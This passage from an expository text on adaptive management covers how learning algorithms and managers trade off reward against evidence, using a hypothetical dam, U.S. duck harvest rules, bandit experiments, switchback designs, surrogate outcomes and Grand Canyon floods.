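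Such a result is a legitimate reason not to probe, and Walters accepts that many proposed experiments are too expensive or too risky compared with the best policy already available. But he adds that people are often wrong to assume that a sound policy is available. The dam calculation makes that assumption by giving "no change" a value of zero and treating the 7 million gain as still available in year 13. If the fish are declining under normal releases, that gain may be gone by then.

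### Thirty years of duck seasons

Since 1995, duck managers in the United States have instead chosen the hunting rules that look best each year and learned from the results. The federal government limits the season's length and the daily bag in each of four *flyways*, the broad routes along which ducks migrate. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes the yearly cycle. Staff survey breeding ducks and prairie ponds from the air, band birds and send questionnaires to hunters. An optimization program then finds the best package of rules (closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal) for every combination of duck numbers, habitat conditions and model weights. Each weight is the probability that a particular model of the duck population is right. After the rules are chosen, each model predicts the next breeding population, and staff use the survey results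 to update the weights by Bayes' rule.

The program's original models came from two disputes about mallards. The first was over whether hunting deaths are *additive*, so that every duck shot is one more duck dead that year, or *compensatory*, so that they are offset because more of the remaining ducks survive the winter. The second was over whether crowding reduces reproduction strongly or weakly. Combining the two answers to each question gives four models. Hunting must be most cautious if deaths are additive and the crowding effect is weak, and can be heaviest if deaths are compensatory and the effect is strong.

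Ten years of updating settled one dispute much better than the other. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005), models with a weak crowding effect held 91 percent of the weight, while models with additive hunting deaths held 58 percent, which the report calls "equivocal". Equal starting weights would have put both figures at 50 percent. The program had learned a good deal about reproduction but very little about the effect of hunting, the only part of the system it controls.

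A likely reason is that the learning is passive. Droughts and wet years change the number of ducks and ponds, which gives managers evidence about reproduction without any intervention. Harvest rates change much less unless someone changes the rules, and the program picks the rules that are best under the current weights, without valuing what managers could learn from different ones. Even a deliberate change would be an imprecise test, since the number of ducks shot under given rules also depends on the weather, the timing of migration and how many hunters go out.

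The Service has since replaced the four mid-continent models with a single one that estimates both the effect of hunting on survival and the strength of crowding, and it updates the estimates and their margins of error with each year's data. The estimates can fall between the old hypotheses, but the new model can't make up for too little variation in past hunting seasons. For western mallards, the Service uses a simpler model with a multiplier on harvest, which the traditional version fixes at 1 by treating all hunting deaths as additive. The latest estimates of the multiplier are 1.29 for Alaska and 0.57 farther south, and the Service warns readers to interpret them cautiously. When the pandemic stopped the surveys in 2020 and 2021, the Service used the models' own predictions in their place. It could still set seasons that way, but those predictions provided no evidence about whether the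 models were right.

The objectives have changed more than once, only partly because managers came to doubt that harvest measured what hunters valued. The basic aim for mallards is still the largest total harvest over the long term. In 2003 the flyway councils, which represent the states, asked the Service to rule out closed seasons whenever the mid-continent population was at or above 5.5 million. The Service agreed because its analysis suggested that closures above that level weren't needed to sustain the harvest. Five years later it removed Alaska's mallards from this stock and had to lower the threshold. Subtracting the Alaskan birds gave 5.25 million, but in simulations with that threshold the season closed 70 percent more often in two of the flyways, so the Service settled on 4.75 million. On the Atlantic coast, where the rules now depend on four other kinds of duck, the aim is 98 percent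 of their maximum combined harvest.

The restriction on closures was reasonable given the evidence, but it reduces how much managers can learn, and the program's objective does not account for that loss. A closed season would give the strongest contrast with a liberal one, but managers can now observe that contrast only when mallards are scarce.

For the 2025 season, the inputs were 6.61 million mid-continent mallards and 5.16 million ponds, and the optimal choice was liberal rules in all four flyways. The Service expected hunters to take about 11 percent of adult male mid-continent mallards. The 2026 mallard count was 5.9 million, 11 percent below the year before and 26 percent below the long-term average, according to a Ducks Unlimited statement on HuntingLife's *Pro Staff Blog*. According to the same statement, the newest annual report still points to liberal rules in every flyway for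 the 2027 season. Drieslein (2026), in *Outdoor Insights*, quotes one interviewee who thinks a moderate season is closer than it has been for some time, though still "a couple of steps away".

How much duck hunters have lost through passive learning depends on whether a better answer about hunting deaths would have changed the seasons. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* reports biologists' view that water on the prairies affects yearly duck numbers far more than hunting does at current levels. If liberal seasons would be best under either hypothesis about hunting deaths, the value of information is close to zero and the managers were right not to probe for it. This argument is sound for harvests near the present rate but weaker for a population that keeps shrinking, because managers would then need to know how mallards respond to hunting at population sizes that managers have little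 recent experience with.

The program's future is also less certain than its long record suggests. In August 2026 the government replaced its yearly rulemaking with a memorandum that covers three seasons. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026) promises that yearly harvest decisions will continue and that the memorandum can be changed before the three seasons end if those decisions require it. The Wisconsin Waterfowl Association goes further, saying that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service is withdrawing from the adaptive program for lack of resources. This is one state group's account, but the Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report 2023* (2024) lists a talk titled "An emerging crisis for AHM" (adaptive harvest management) by Fred Johnson and Scott Boomer, who coordinates the program's working group.

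### Low regret, little evidence

Researchers who design learners often measure the cost of learning as *regret*, the reward a learner misses by not taking the best action every time. Over T decisions it is

Regret(T) = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

where μ(a) is the average reward from action a, μ* is the largest of these averages, and aₜ is the action taken at decision t. A learner that never explores can have enormous regret, like the one at the dam that misses 7 million dollars a year without finding out. A learner that explores forever at random also has high regret, because it keeps taking actions that it has good reason to think are worse. A learner built to minimize regret tries everything early on and then drops the apparent losers as fast as it safely can.

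This aim suits a task in which every decision counts and the only goal is to do well. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Returning Agents*, Ai and Xu apply it to removing invasive pythons from the Florida Everglades. A central agency there directs a few contractors, who each know only their own survey results. The agency may have to pay a contractor to search somewhere that looks unpromising. Ai and Xu show that waiting can be cheaper, because a contractor's own further searching will often lead them to prefer the place the agency had in mind. In their experiments, a policy that mixed waiting with bonuses came close to the lowest possible regret and paid out much less than one that always offered a bonus.

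The difficulty comes afterward, when someone wants to judge the learner's policy. For example, a phone program might choose 1,000 times between two versions of a walking prompt, the better of which gets people to take 50 more steps on average. The table compares sending the worse version 50, 10 or 3 percent of the time. The last column gives the size of an evenly split trial that would measure the difference just as precisely, if results vary by the same amount for both versions.

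| Times the worse version goes out | Regret (steps) | Equivalent evenly split trial |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25,000 | 1,000 prompts |
| 100 | 5,000 | 360 prompts |
| 30 | 1,500 | 116 prompts |

The learner with the lowest regret made 1,000 decisions but produced only about as much evidence as an evenly split trial of 116. This does little harm to users if it dropped the right version. But an overseer who wants to know whether the chosen version is better, and by how much, will get an estimate with a margin of error nearly three times as wide as an even split of the 1,000 decisions would give.

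The averages in the log can also mislead. A version that does badly by chance in its first few tries gets few more, so its average stays too low, while a version with a lucky start keeps being tried until its average falls toward its true value. Rejected options therefore tend to look worse than they are. Suppose that high releases at the dam do add 0.4 to ln N and that the learner tries one. The count has a 21 percent chance of falling below what is typical after a normal release, and a learner that then gave up on high releases would never collect the evidence that it was wrong. Standard statistical tests assume that the results did not influence the choice of treatment, so applying them to such a log can give false confidence.

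Gazi and colleagues treat this as a problem of repeated deployments, in which a learner adapts while in use, and people then analyze the data it leaves and use their findings to design the next version. Human oversight has the most influence during the analysis, which depends on data that the learner had no incentive to collect. A designer can provide for this by setting a minimum probability for each acceptable action and recording the probability every time. In the table, trying the worse version 100 times instead of 30 triples the evidence and adds 3,500 steps of regret. That is usually worthwhile for a program that someone will have to review, renew or copy. The minimum should not apply to actions that might do serious harm, and it would need separate justification at the dam, where even one probe costs 5 million dollars.

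Dual control, like regret, ignores the value of evidence to others if its reward covers only the system being controlled. It counts how a trial's results would improve its own later decisions, but not how a regulator, a successor or another river's manager could use them. Suppose a second, identical dam could rely on the same trial. At a 10 percent discount rate, the information would then be worth 17.8 million dollars in total and the trial would cost 14.0 million, but the owner who pays for it would receive only half of the value, or 8.9 million.

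## Designing experiments that a noisy system can answer

Suppose the dam's owner makes a high release, and four years later 15,000 adult fish return instead of the usual 10,000. The effect of the release is the difference between 15,000 and the number that would have returned without it, which may not have been 10,000. Nobody can observe that number, because the owner can't both make the release and not make it. Walters concludes that every experiment needs a model to predict the unobserved outcome. The model may be a neighboring river, the same river in earlier years or a set of equations, and any of these can be wrong.

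### Predicting the untreated outcome

The easiest prediction, that a river will carry on as before, is least reliable after a bad year, which is when managers are most likely to act. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, points out that people tend to notice environmental problems at their most extreme, and that extreme years usually give way to more ordinary ones without intervention. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If a count of 6,100 adults prompts the owner to make a high release, the best guess for the next count is still about 10,000, a rise of 64 percent, even if the release has no effect. A learner that made high releases after bad counts would record many such recoveries and could wrongly credit them to the releases. Lee calls this "superstitious learning".

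A better prediction uses a *control*, a similar river where releases stay normal. Suppose typical counts rise from 10,000 to 15,000 on the dam's river after a change in releases, and from 8,000 to 10,000 on the control river over the same years. The dam's river gained 50 percent and the control gained 25 percent, so the estimated effect is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, a 20 percent increase. This comparison cancels any constant difference between the rivers and any change that affects both equally. It assumes that counts on both rivers would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. Walters sees no general reason to trust a control river more than a river's own past, unless the experimenter can pick many treated and untreated rivers at random. An owner with old records can at least check how closely counts on the two rivers tracked each other before the experiment.

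If every river is going to get high releases eventually, managers can stagger the starts. Four dams might switch in years 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the rivers that haven't switched yet would serve as controls. A good year at sea would raise all four counts together, whereas a real effect should appear on each river at about the same interval after its own switch. Staggering can also show whether a benefit builds up or fades. This is hard to tell from one river, because a change in the third year after the switch could be due to that year's weather. The design's weakness is that no control remains after the last river switches.

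### The dam trial's chance of success

The *statistical power* of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. Suppose high releases really do raise the number of returning adults by 50 percent, which adds ln 1.5, or 0.405, to ln N. The owner makes four high and four normal releases over eight years and compares the averages. The luck of the year has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error of the difference is

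SE = 0.5 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.354.

A two-sided test at the 5 percent level reports an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If releases do nothing, it gives a false alarm in one trial out of twenty. With the normal approximation, its power is about

Φ(0.405/SE − 1.96),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For this trial the result is 21 percent. The owner would spend 20 million dollars for about one chance in five of detecting a real increase of half. Reaching 80 percent power on this river alone would take 48 springs.

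Comparing the treated river with a control river removes the random variation they share. If the logarithms of their counts correlate at 0.8, the yearly difference between them has a variance of 2 × 0.5² × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, or a standard deviation of 0.316. That raises the power to 44 percent. Using four such pairs halves the standard error and raises the power to 95 percent.

| Eight-year design | Standard error | Smallest increase the test can report | Power for a 50% increase |
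|---|---|---|---|
| One river | 0.354 | 100% | 21% |
| One river and a control | 0.224 | 55% | 44% |
| Four rivers, each with a control | 0.112 | 24% | 95% |

The table also shows that significant results from a weak trial overestimate the benefit. In a trial on one river, the estimated increase must be at least 100 percent, twice the true increase, to be significant. An owner who acts only on significant results will therefore either miss the benefit or badly overestimate it.

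Subtracting the counts of a poorly matched control is worse than using no control, because subtraction reduces the noise only if the correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, the power falls to 16 percent. A regression that gives the control less weight would avoid this loss, but it has to estimate the weight from the same few years of data.

All these figures assume that river-years are independent, apart from the correlation within each pair. That is, luck doesn't carry over from one year to the next, and the variation left after subtracting the control is unrelated from pair to pair. This probably doesn't hold for real fish, because the adults that return from the first spring are the parents of the fifth spring's young, and ocean conditions can stay good or bad for years. In the largest design, four dams make high releases at a total cost of 80 million dollars. If the four yearly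 differences correlate with one another at just 0.3, the power of that design drops from 95 to 75 percent.

The owner can get more out of a small trial by not requiring significance at the 5 percent level. Lee argues that this is a laboratory standard, and that public policy usually requires only that a conclusion be "more likely than not". He equates this with a p-value below 0.5, which isn't quite right, because a p-value is not the probability that a treatment fails. But a calculation for the dam supports his point. With a 40 percent chance that high releases help, as in the earlier value-of-information example, the owner should adopt them after eight years on one river if the estimated increase exceeds about 25 percent. Under that rule, the owner would adopt them 69 percent of the time if they help and 27 percent of the time if they don't. The rule would be worth 1.1 million dollars a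 year, compared with 0.5 million for waiting for significance at the 5 percent level. Because it produces many more false alarms, it suits releases that the owner can later stop much better than actions that do permanent harm.

### Taking turns in time

Some systems have no good control. On the Columbia River, dam operators allowed higher spring flows to carry young salmon downstream faster and reduce their exposure to predators. This "water budget" cost more than 40 million dollars a year in lost power. Walters could hardly imagine a worse-planned experiment, because survival at sea, habitat work, hatchery practices and other uses of the water were all changing in the same years. Nobody could have said which change was responsible for what happened to the salmon. This problem is called *confounding*, and it occurs when possible causes change together.

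Walters proposed varying the spring flows from year to year on a planned schedule, or at least pairing high and baseline flows in two-year blocks. A gradual change, such as a decline in survival at sea, would then affect high and baseline years about equally and mostly cancel out. Running baseline flows in half the years would also cut the loss of hydropower by about half. The plan would have addressed the confounding but not the noise. If Columbia salmon vary as much as the fish at the dam, eight years of alternation would have had only a 21 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent effect.

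He describes a similar opportunity on the Hudson River, where power plants draw in and kill larval fish. After fishery closures in the mid-1980s, the number of striped bass larvae rose enormously, but the number of juveniles apparently did not. Crowding may have reduced the larvae's chances of survival, in which case the deaths at the plants might hardly matter. But survival declined steadily through the 1980s, and cleaner sewage, which made the river less fertile, could explain that equally well. Nuclear plants have to shut down for refueling anyway. If they all did so on the same two-year cycle, the number of larvae they kill would rise and fall in a pattern that sewage treatment could not produce. Coordinating the shutdowns would cost several million dollars a year, while the cooling towers that environmental groups wanted could cost as much as a billion.

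Online marketplaces use the same design and call it a *switchback*. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that wants to compare fares of $2.00 and $2.20 a mile. It divides 20,000 ride requests into 20 blocks of 1,000 and flips a coin to set the fare for each block. This produces 20,000 outcomes but only 20 independent assignments, so anyone who analyzes the requests as 20,000 separate trials will be far too confident in the result.

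Choosing releases by coin flip is better than strict alternation because a regular schedule can coincide with a natural cycle. If the dam's fish happened to return in large numbers every second year and the releases also alternated yearly, the natural cycle would be mistaken for an effect of the releases. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) warns that any fixed block length creates a regular pattern, and therefore randomizes how long each block lasts. With very few blocks, though, coin flips can produce very unequal numbers of treated and untreated blocks. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) studies several units switching at once and finds that forcing equal numbers of treated and untreated units often gives more precise results in small samples. By the same logic, the dam's owner should fix the number of high releases at four and randomize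 their order.

### Effects that linger

Alternation works only if the effect of one treatment has faded before the next measurement. Suppose half the benefit of a high release carries over to the following spring, perhaps because the water has cleaned the gravel where fish spawn. If releases alternate every year, each high year gets the full benefit b and each normal year gets b/2, so the measured effect is b/2. Permanent high releases would deliver 1.5b, three times as much. The owner could correct this by running each treatment for two years in a row and discarding the first year of each pair, but that would leave only half the data.

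Liu and Zhong build this kind of discarding into a test. The company divides the experiment into sections in advance and keeps those that happened to have one fare throughout. If it believes that a fare affects drivers' locations for the next 200 requests, it drops the first 200 requests from each of these sections. It then computes the difference in completed trips between the two fares. To see how large a difference chance alone could produce, it uses a computer to randomly reassign the sections' fares thousands of times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. The test remains valid with few blocks and works without requiring outcomes to follow a bell curve. But it assumes that the company is right about the 200 requests and that riders don't respond to future fares, for example by waiting for a discount they expect.

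They also provide a test of how long effects last, but it gives only a minimum. If the data show that effects last at least 100 requests but not that they last longer, the experiment may have had too few blocks to detect longer effects. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) finds in simulations that methods built for short carryover can give noticeably biased results when effects never fully die out.

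A test of this kind can be valid and still have little chance of detecting an effect. There are 70 ways to choose which four of eight springs get high releases. For a two-sided p-value below 5 percent, the real schedule must produce the most extreme difference of all 70, which happens only if every count after a high release is above, or below, every count after a normal one.

### Trials that are too small for the question

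Government biologists on the Fraser River offered a small test instead of increasing the number of sockeye spawners throughout the system. The small test was cheaper and had statistical advantages. Managers could repeat it and use the other sites as controls, which they could not do with a system-wide increase because there is only one Fraser.

But as Walters and Hilborn objected, the pilot could not have shown fish recolonizing abandoned spawning grounds. They thought only a large increase in spawners across the river would trigger that. At a single site, extra spawners would mostly crowd one another. If some moved to empty, unmonitored grounds, a survey of the site would have counted them as losses. The pilot could then have suggested that the river was full when most of it was empty. More years or more pilot sites would only have made people more confident in that conclusion. The recovery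 of the Fraser's pink salmon shows that a recovery can depend heavily on fish that move to other grounds.

A good result from the pilot would still have been useful evidence. If extra spawners help even at one crowded site, they are likely to help across the river. But a bad result would have been weak evidence against adding them. Before agreeing to a small trial, an overseer should therefore ask whether the hoped-for benefit depends on something spreading beyond the trial's boundary.

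The opposite error, overestimating an effect, is also common. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) reports it for heating and cooling. For instance, heat passes between rooms, so equipment next door could supply part of the heating or cooling for the rooms in the trial and inflate the measured savings.

Such errors often come from *spillover*, in which treating one unit changes the outcome for another. Suppose 100 drivers can each make one trip, and 200 people want a ride. The company gives half of them a discount, and those 100 people take 60 of the trips while the other 100 take 40. The discount seems to raise ridership by 50 percent, but discounted riders were only taking cars from the others. If everyone got the discount, there would still be 100 trips, because there are only 100 drivers. Switching the whole city between fares avoids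 this error, which is a main reason companies use switchbacks, but it leaves a few dozen time blocks to compare instead of thousands of individually assigned riders.

Spillover between rivers would usually hide an effect. If adults from the treated river stray into the control river to spawn, counts rise in both rivers and the difference between them shrinks. Choosing a control farther away reduces straying, but the two rivers are then likely to share less of their weather and have less correlated counts.

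### When the learner chooses the treatment

In all these designs, a fixed schedule or a coin flip determines who gets which treatment. A learner chooses treatments itself, often for reasons that also affect the outcome, which creates confounding. Suppose a phone program sends walking prompts 80 percent of the time when people are at home and 20 percent of the time when they are at work. Without a prompt, people walk an average of 300 steps in the next half hour at home and 100 at work. A prompt adds 50 steps in either place. If half the decisions occur in each place, people walk an average of 310 steps after a prompt and 140 without one. Comparing these averages would suggest a benefit of 170 steps, more than three times the real one.

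If the program recorded the probability of each choice, an analyst can correct this by weighting each record by 1 divided by the probability of the action taken. The rare prompts at work then count for more, and the estimate returns to 50 steps. Gazi and colleagues describe an extension that estimates how a different policy would have performed, in which each weight is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. *Doubly robust* methods combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes, and their estimates approach the truth with enough data if either the weights or the model is right.

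Weighting gives designers another reason to set a minimum probability for each action. A record of an action that had a 3 percent chance counts 33 times, so one unusual record can change the result. With a minimum of 10 percent, no record counts more than ten times. A minimum also matters because weighting can't make up for missing records of an action that had no chance of being chosen. When a policy is evaluated over a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply, so a weight of 2 at each of ten decisions gives a combined weight of 1,024.

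Recording the probabilities is hard because they depend on all the information the learner had at the time. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure in one deployment of HeartSteps. When recent step counts arrived late, the program filled the gaps with estimates and used those to decide whether to send a prompt. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, which no one had saved, so the researchers couldn't reconstruct how the program had made those decisions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend keeping the exact inputs, including estimated ones, along with the state of the model and the random seeds. For two of their other programs, the researchers recomputed every update from the stored data and confirmed that it matched the log, a test that any overseer could require.

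Correct weights remove the bias that a learner's choices introduce, but they can't make up for data it never collected. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies of trials in which earlier results change the odds of receiving each treatment. In one simulated trial with 116 participants, a rule that favors the most promising treatment gave the better one to 88 percent of them, but its power to detect the difference was 24 percent, compared with 90 percent for an even split. In another simulation, with 600 participants, an adaptive trial gave the better treatment to 58 percent of people and had 85 percent power, compared with 74 percent for an ordinary trial. The adaptive trial also used a more sophisticated analysis, so the gain in power may not have come from the adaptation.

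### One learner, many people

Data from a single phone user are scarce and noisy, so designers often let a learning algorithm *pool* data across users, using everyone's results to decide what to do for each person. Pooling violates the usual statistical assumption that people are independent, because a few early users who do well by chance can change the prompts that everyone gets.

Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024), in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, show that a trial run by a bandit can give very different results when repeated, even with many participants. A bandit is a simple learner that ignores how its actions affect later situations. In their smallest example, each person gets two decisions. A prompt has no effect the first time and lowers the outcome by 0.25 the second time, because people have grown tired of it. The learner assigns first-round prompts by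 coin flip, then favors whichever option did slightly better. Since prompts had no effect in the first round, chance alone determines which option that is. If the learner gives it to 95 percent of people in the second round, the average outcome over both rounds will be about −0.12 if prompts looked better and about −0.01 if they looked worse. Even with 100,000 participants, repeated trials fall into two separate groups around these results, and a researcher who runs just one trial can't tell from its narrow margin of error that the other result was equally likely.

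A more realistic simulation had 50 decisions per person. For a learner that nearly always picks the apparent winner, ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true average only 61 percent of the time with 100 people and 23 percent with 1,000. Adding people narrowed the intervals much faster than it made the results more consistent. This learner had a minimum probability for each action, so a minimum alone is not enough to make these intervals reliable.

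The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to have the probabilities change smoothly with the evidence:

P(prompt) = p + (1 − 2p) / (1 + exp(−s d))

Here p is the minimum probability, d is the estimated advantage of sending a prompt, and s sets how sharply the learner responds to d. When d is close to zero, the learner sends prompts about half the time instead of switching abruptly to a high or low probability. The intervals from this rule, computed with a formula that allows for dependence between people, contained the true average 98 percent of the time with 100 people and 95.5 percent with 1,000. But the learner's average reward was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the learner that switched abruptly and 0.05 for random prompts.

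That loss may not be typical. Zhang and colleagues also ran both learners in a simulation based on Oralytics, a program that prompts people to brush their teeth. The learners earned nearly equal rewards, and ordinary intervals worked for both. Designers don't know in advance which kind of setting they face, so they have good reason to simulate the analysis as well as the learner before deployment.

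Other recent methods improve the analysis of adaptive experiments. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) derives margins of error that are usually too wide, which is the safer mistake. *Efficient Statistical Estimation for Sequential Adaptive Experiments with Implications for Adaptive Designs* (2025) offers a more precise estimator and tests it in simulations. Song and colleagues find that the field has not settled on one correction. They also find that, among studies where each property was relevant, 26 of 32 measured power, but only 8 of 35 measured bias and 5 of 12 measured whether confidence intervals contained the truth as often as they should. Only two of the 36 studies dealt with phone-based health programs. For pooling, Gazi and colleagues say that the proven methods cover only simple learners with smooth policies. They consider it an open problem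 to find methods that work for many kinds of learner and tolerate a wrong model.

An overseer who can't wait for that theory could run several separate learners. For example, a company could randomly split 1,000 people into ten groups of 100, each with its own learner that never sees the other groups' data. The ten group averages are then independent, so ordinary statistics applies to them, though with a sample size of ten. In the 50-decision simulation, the learner that jumps to the apparent winner earned an average reward of 0.43 with 100 people and 0.46 with 1,000, so splitting would reduce the reward by about 7 percent. The average over ten groups would vary less from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 instead of 0.04. But it would measure how well a learner does with 100 users, which may differ from how well it does with a million.

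## Judging actions whose results arrive late

A trial can have good controls and enough sites and still give its answer after most of the decisions that needed it.

### Decisions that nobody has scored

The learner at the dam acts once a year, so it sets four releases before the first count comes in. If it revised the flow every week, it would make 4 × 52 = 208 decisions in the same time. If the owner copied it to 12 dams, the copies would make 2,496. The number of unscored decisions is

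decisions per year × delay in years × number of sites.

This backlog stays at 208 decisions per site once results start to arrive, because each week brings one score and one new decision at every site. If the first score reveals serious harm and the owner switches the learner off that day, the effects of the other 207 decisions will keep arriving for almost four years. The 12 copies also aren't 12 independent judgments. If they share a policy, the same wrong belief about the river will affect releases at every dam before any count can correct it.

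Delay can also make a learner overcorrect. Suppose a 5 percent larger release would be enough to restore the fish, and the learner adds 5 percent every spring until the count recovers. It will have made four increases before the result of the first appears in the count. To avoid this, the learner needs to account for the releases it has already made. Gazi and colleagues point out that a designer can always define the state as the system's whole history, although that history may be too large to use in practice.

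### Finding the action responsible

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a result. We have so far assumed that all the dam's fish return after four years. Suppose instead that a fifth return after three years, three fifths after four and a fifth after five. A single high release that produces 50 percent more adults would then raise the counts in three successive years by 10, 30 and 10 percent, and chance variation could easily hide all three increases. But biologists can read a fish's age from growth rings on its scales. If they group the adults by the spring in which they hatched, the whole 50 percent increase shows up in one group. Paying biologists to do this may help more than paying for a better algorithm.

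Learning algorithms usually pass credit backward through time. In Q-learning, a reward first changes the estimate for the action just before it. On the next pass through the same events, it changes the estimate for the action before that, and so on. With weekly decisions and a four-year delay, credit needs about 208 passes to reach the action responsible. A simulator can run these passes quickly, and a program can replay its stored records as often as necessary. But replay adds no evidence, because one spring's spawning still has only one outcome.

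The total reward that follows an action includes random variation from every later week. A lower discount factor γ makes learning steadier by giving those weeks less weight. Gazi and colleagues explain discounting by treating the process as if it continued after each step only with probability γ. If weekly rewards vary independently with standard deviation σ, the discounted total has a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − γ²).

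| γ per week | Planning horizon | Weight of a result four years later | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 weeks | 81% | 22.4σ |
| 0.99 | 100 weeks | 12% | 7.1σ |
| 0.95 | 20 weeks | 0.002% | 3.2σ |

Lowering γ from 0.999 to 0.99 cuts the noise to about a third, which makes immediate effects three times easier to detect. But it cuts the weight of the four-year result even more, making that result about twice as hard to detect. Suppose a high release costs 5 million dollars now and brings fish worth 12 million four years later. After discounting, those fish are worth 9.7 million with γ at 0.999 but only 1.5 million with γ at 0.99. The learner with the lower γ would settle on a policy sooner, but that policy would never make a high release.

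The designer can reduce the noise without making the learner short-sighted by crediting each release only with the adults that hatched in the same spring as the release. This removes the luck of all the other years from the calculation. But it requires someone to know how the river works, which is the kind of knowledge model-free methods try to do without.

### Early measures as stand-ins

Rather than wait four years for every count, the owner could use a *surrogate*, an early measurement that takes the place of a later outcome. The number of young fish in the river in autumn is an obvious candidate. The statistician Ross Prentice, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), gave the standard condition for relying on one. Among cases with the same surrogate value, knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction of the final outcome:

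P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

Here Y is the late outcome, S is the surrogate and A is the action. At the dam, two springs that produce equally many young fish must have the same prospects for adult fish, whichever release preceded them. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome.

A surrogate can predict the outcome well in old records and still fail this condition. Suppose a high release produces 50 percent more young fish, but they are thin from crowding and survive at sea at only 60 percent of the usual rate. The number of adults then falls by 10 percent, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In medicine, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of a higher risk of death, and doctors used drugs that suppressed them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on some of these drugs than on a placebo.

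Several early measures together may capture what a single one misses. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines them into a prediction of the late outcome. An analyst first uses older records, which include the late outcome, to estimate E[Y | S], the average late outcome Y for each combination S of early measures. The analyst then computes this prediction for the treated and untreated cases in a new trial and compares the averages.

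Suppose the dam's records show that 0.8 percent of small young fish and 1.8 percent of large ones return as adults. A normal release produces 800,000 small and 200,000 large fish, and a high release produces 1,350,000 small and 150,000 large. The number of young fish rises by 50 percent, but the index rises by only 35 percent, from 10,000 to 13,500 adults, because fewer of the young fish are large.

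The index also works only if the old relationship still holds. If survival at sea has since halved for all fish, the predicted 35 percent increase will still be right, but the release will bring only 1,750 extra adults instead of 3,500. Because the learner's reward depends on the number of fish, the learner will overvalue high releases. The index will miss any effect of a release on survival that none of the early measures reflects.

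Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. With data from the first year and a half, they could have estimated the program's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller than if they had used the full nine years of data. This is encouraging for outcomes like employment, where the early measure is part of the long-term one. It is less encouraging for fish, because a count of young fish in a river is not part of the later count of adults returning from the sea.

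Surrogates are riskier for a learner than for an ordinary trial, because a learner searches for whatever raises its reward. If the reward is based on how many young fish staff count in a trap below the dam, a release that washes more of them past the trap will raise the reward without adding any fish. A learner that can vary the timing and shape of every release will probably run into this problem, though a person comparing two planned releases might never do so.

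The owner can check the index by comparing each adult count with its prediction as the counts come in. If the error is the same after high and normal releases, that suggests conditions have changed. If the error differs between them, that suggests the surrogate condition has failed, which is worse because the learner will have been choosing releases for the wrong reason. This check is weak on one river. If prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, then after four high and four normal springs the owner can conclude that the condition has failed only when the surrogate's estimate of the effect appears to be off by a factor of about 1.7. With 12 independent rivers, the factor falls to about 1.2.

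*Impatient Bandits* (2025), by Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, describes a learner that recommends podcasts people will keep listening to over two months. It starts with a forecast for each show and revises it by Bayes' rule as early listening data and then final results come in, so it can learn before the two months are up without treating early clicks as the goal. In a live test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, it did better than methods that used only the early signals or only the final results. However, the service could observe many two-month outcomes in a year, which let the learner find out how well early listening predicted them, whereas a dam produces only one four-year outcome a year.

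### Floods in the Grand Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River above the Grand Canyon, traps sand that once formed beaches along the river. In 1996 its operators released 45,000 cubic feet of water per second for a week to lift sand off the riverbed and drop it along the banks. They ran shorter floods in 2004 and 2008. Melis (2011) edited a review of all three for the US Geological Survey. Sandbars grew within days, although many eroded again within months. The quick result helped the operators plan later floods. Much of the sand in 1996 came from the lower parts of existing bars, so they timed the next two floods to follow storms that had washed fresh sand into the river.

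The fish took years to respond. Managers had hoped that floods would help the native humpback chub, for example by creating sheltered backwaters for its young, but the strongest response came from rainbow trout, an introduced sport fish. After the flood of March 2008, young trout near the dam survived unusually well, probably because the flood had improved the gravel and the insect supply. Trout also became more common downstream, where they compete with young chub and eat them. A learner rewarded for building sandbars would have scored the 2008 flood as a success within days. Walters found that river modelers had trouble linking rapid changes in flow to slow ecological responses.

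Since 2012, the rules of the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the dam, have allowed it to release a flood when sand from a tributary builds up. Its *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan* lists floods in November of 2012, 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2018, and in April 2023. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026) reported that by early 2026 the floods had generally built up sandbars, but the amount of sand high on the banks was falling because floods were rare and erosion continued. Anyone who judged each flood by its first week would have missed this decline.

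In four summers between 2018 and 2022, the operators also held weekend flows steady to increase the number of midges, which fish eat. Midges lay eggs at the waterline, where the eggs dry out if the water drops, so the operators expected more eggs to survive. After three summers midges had not increased, but caddisflies had become more abundant along the river. Anglers also caught more trout during the steady flows. These early results did not show whether native fish benefited, and scientists wanted further experiments to find out.

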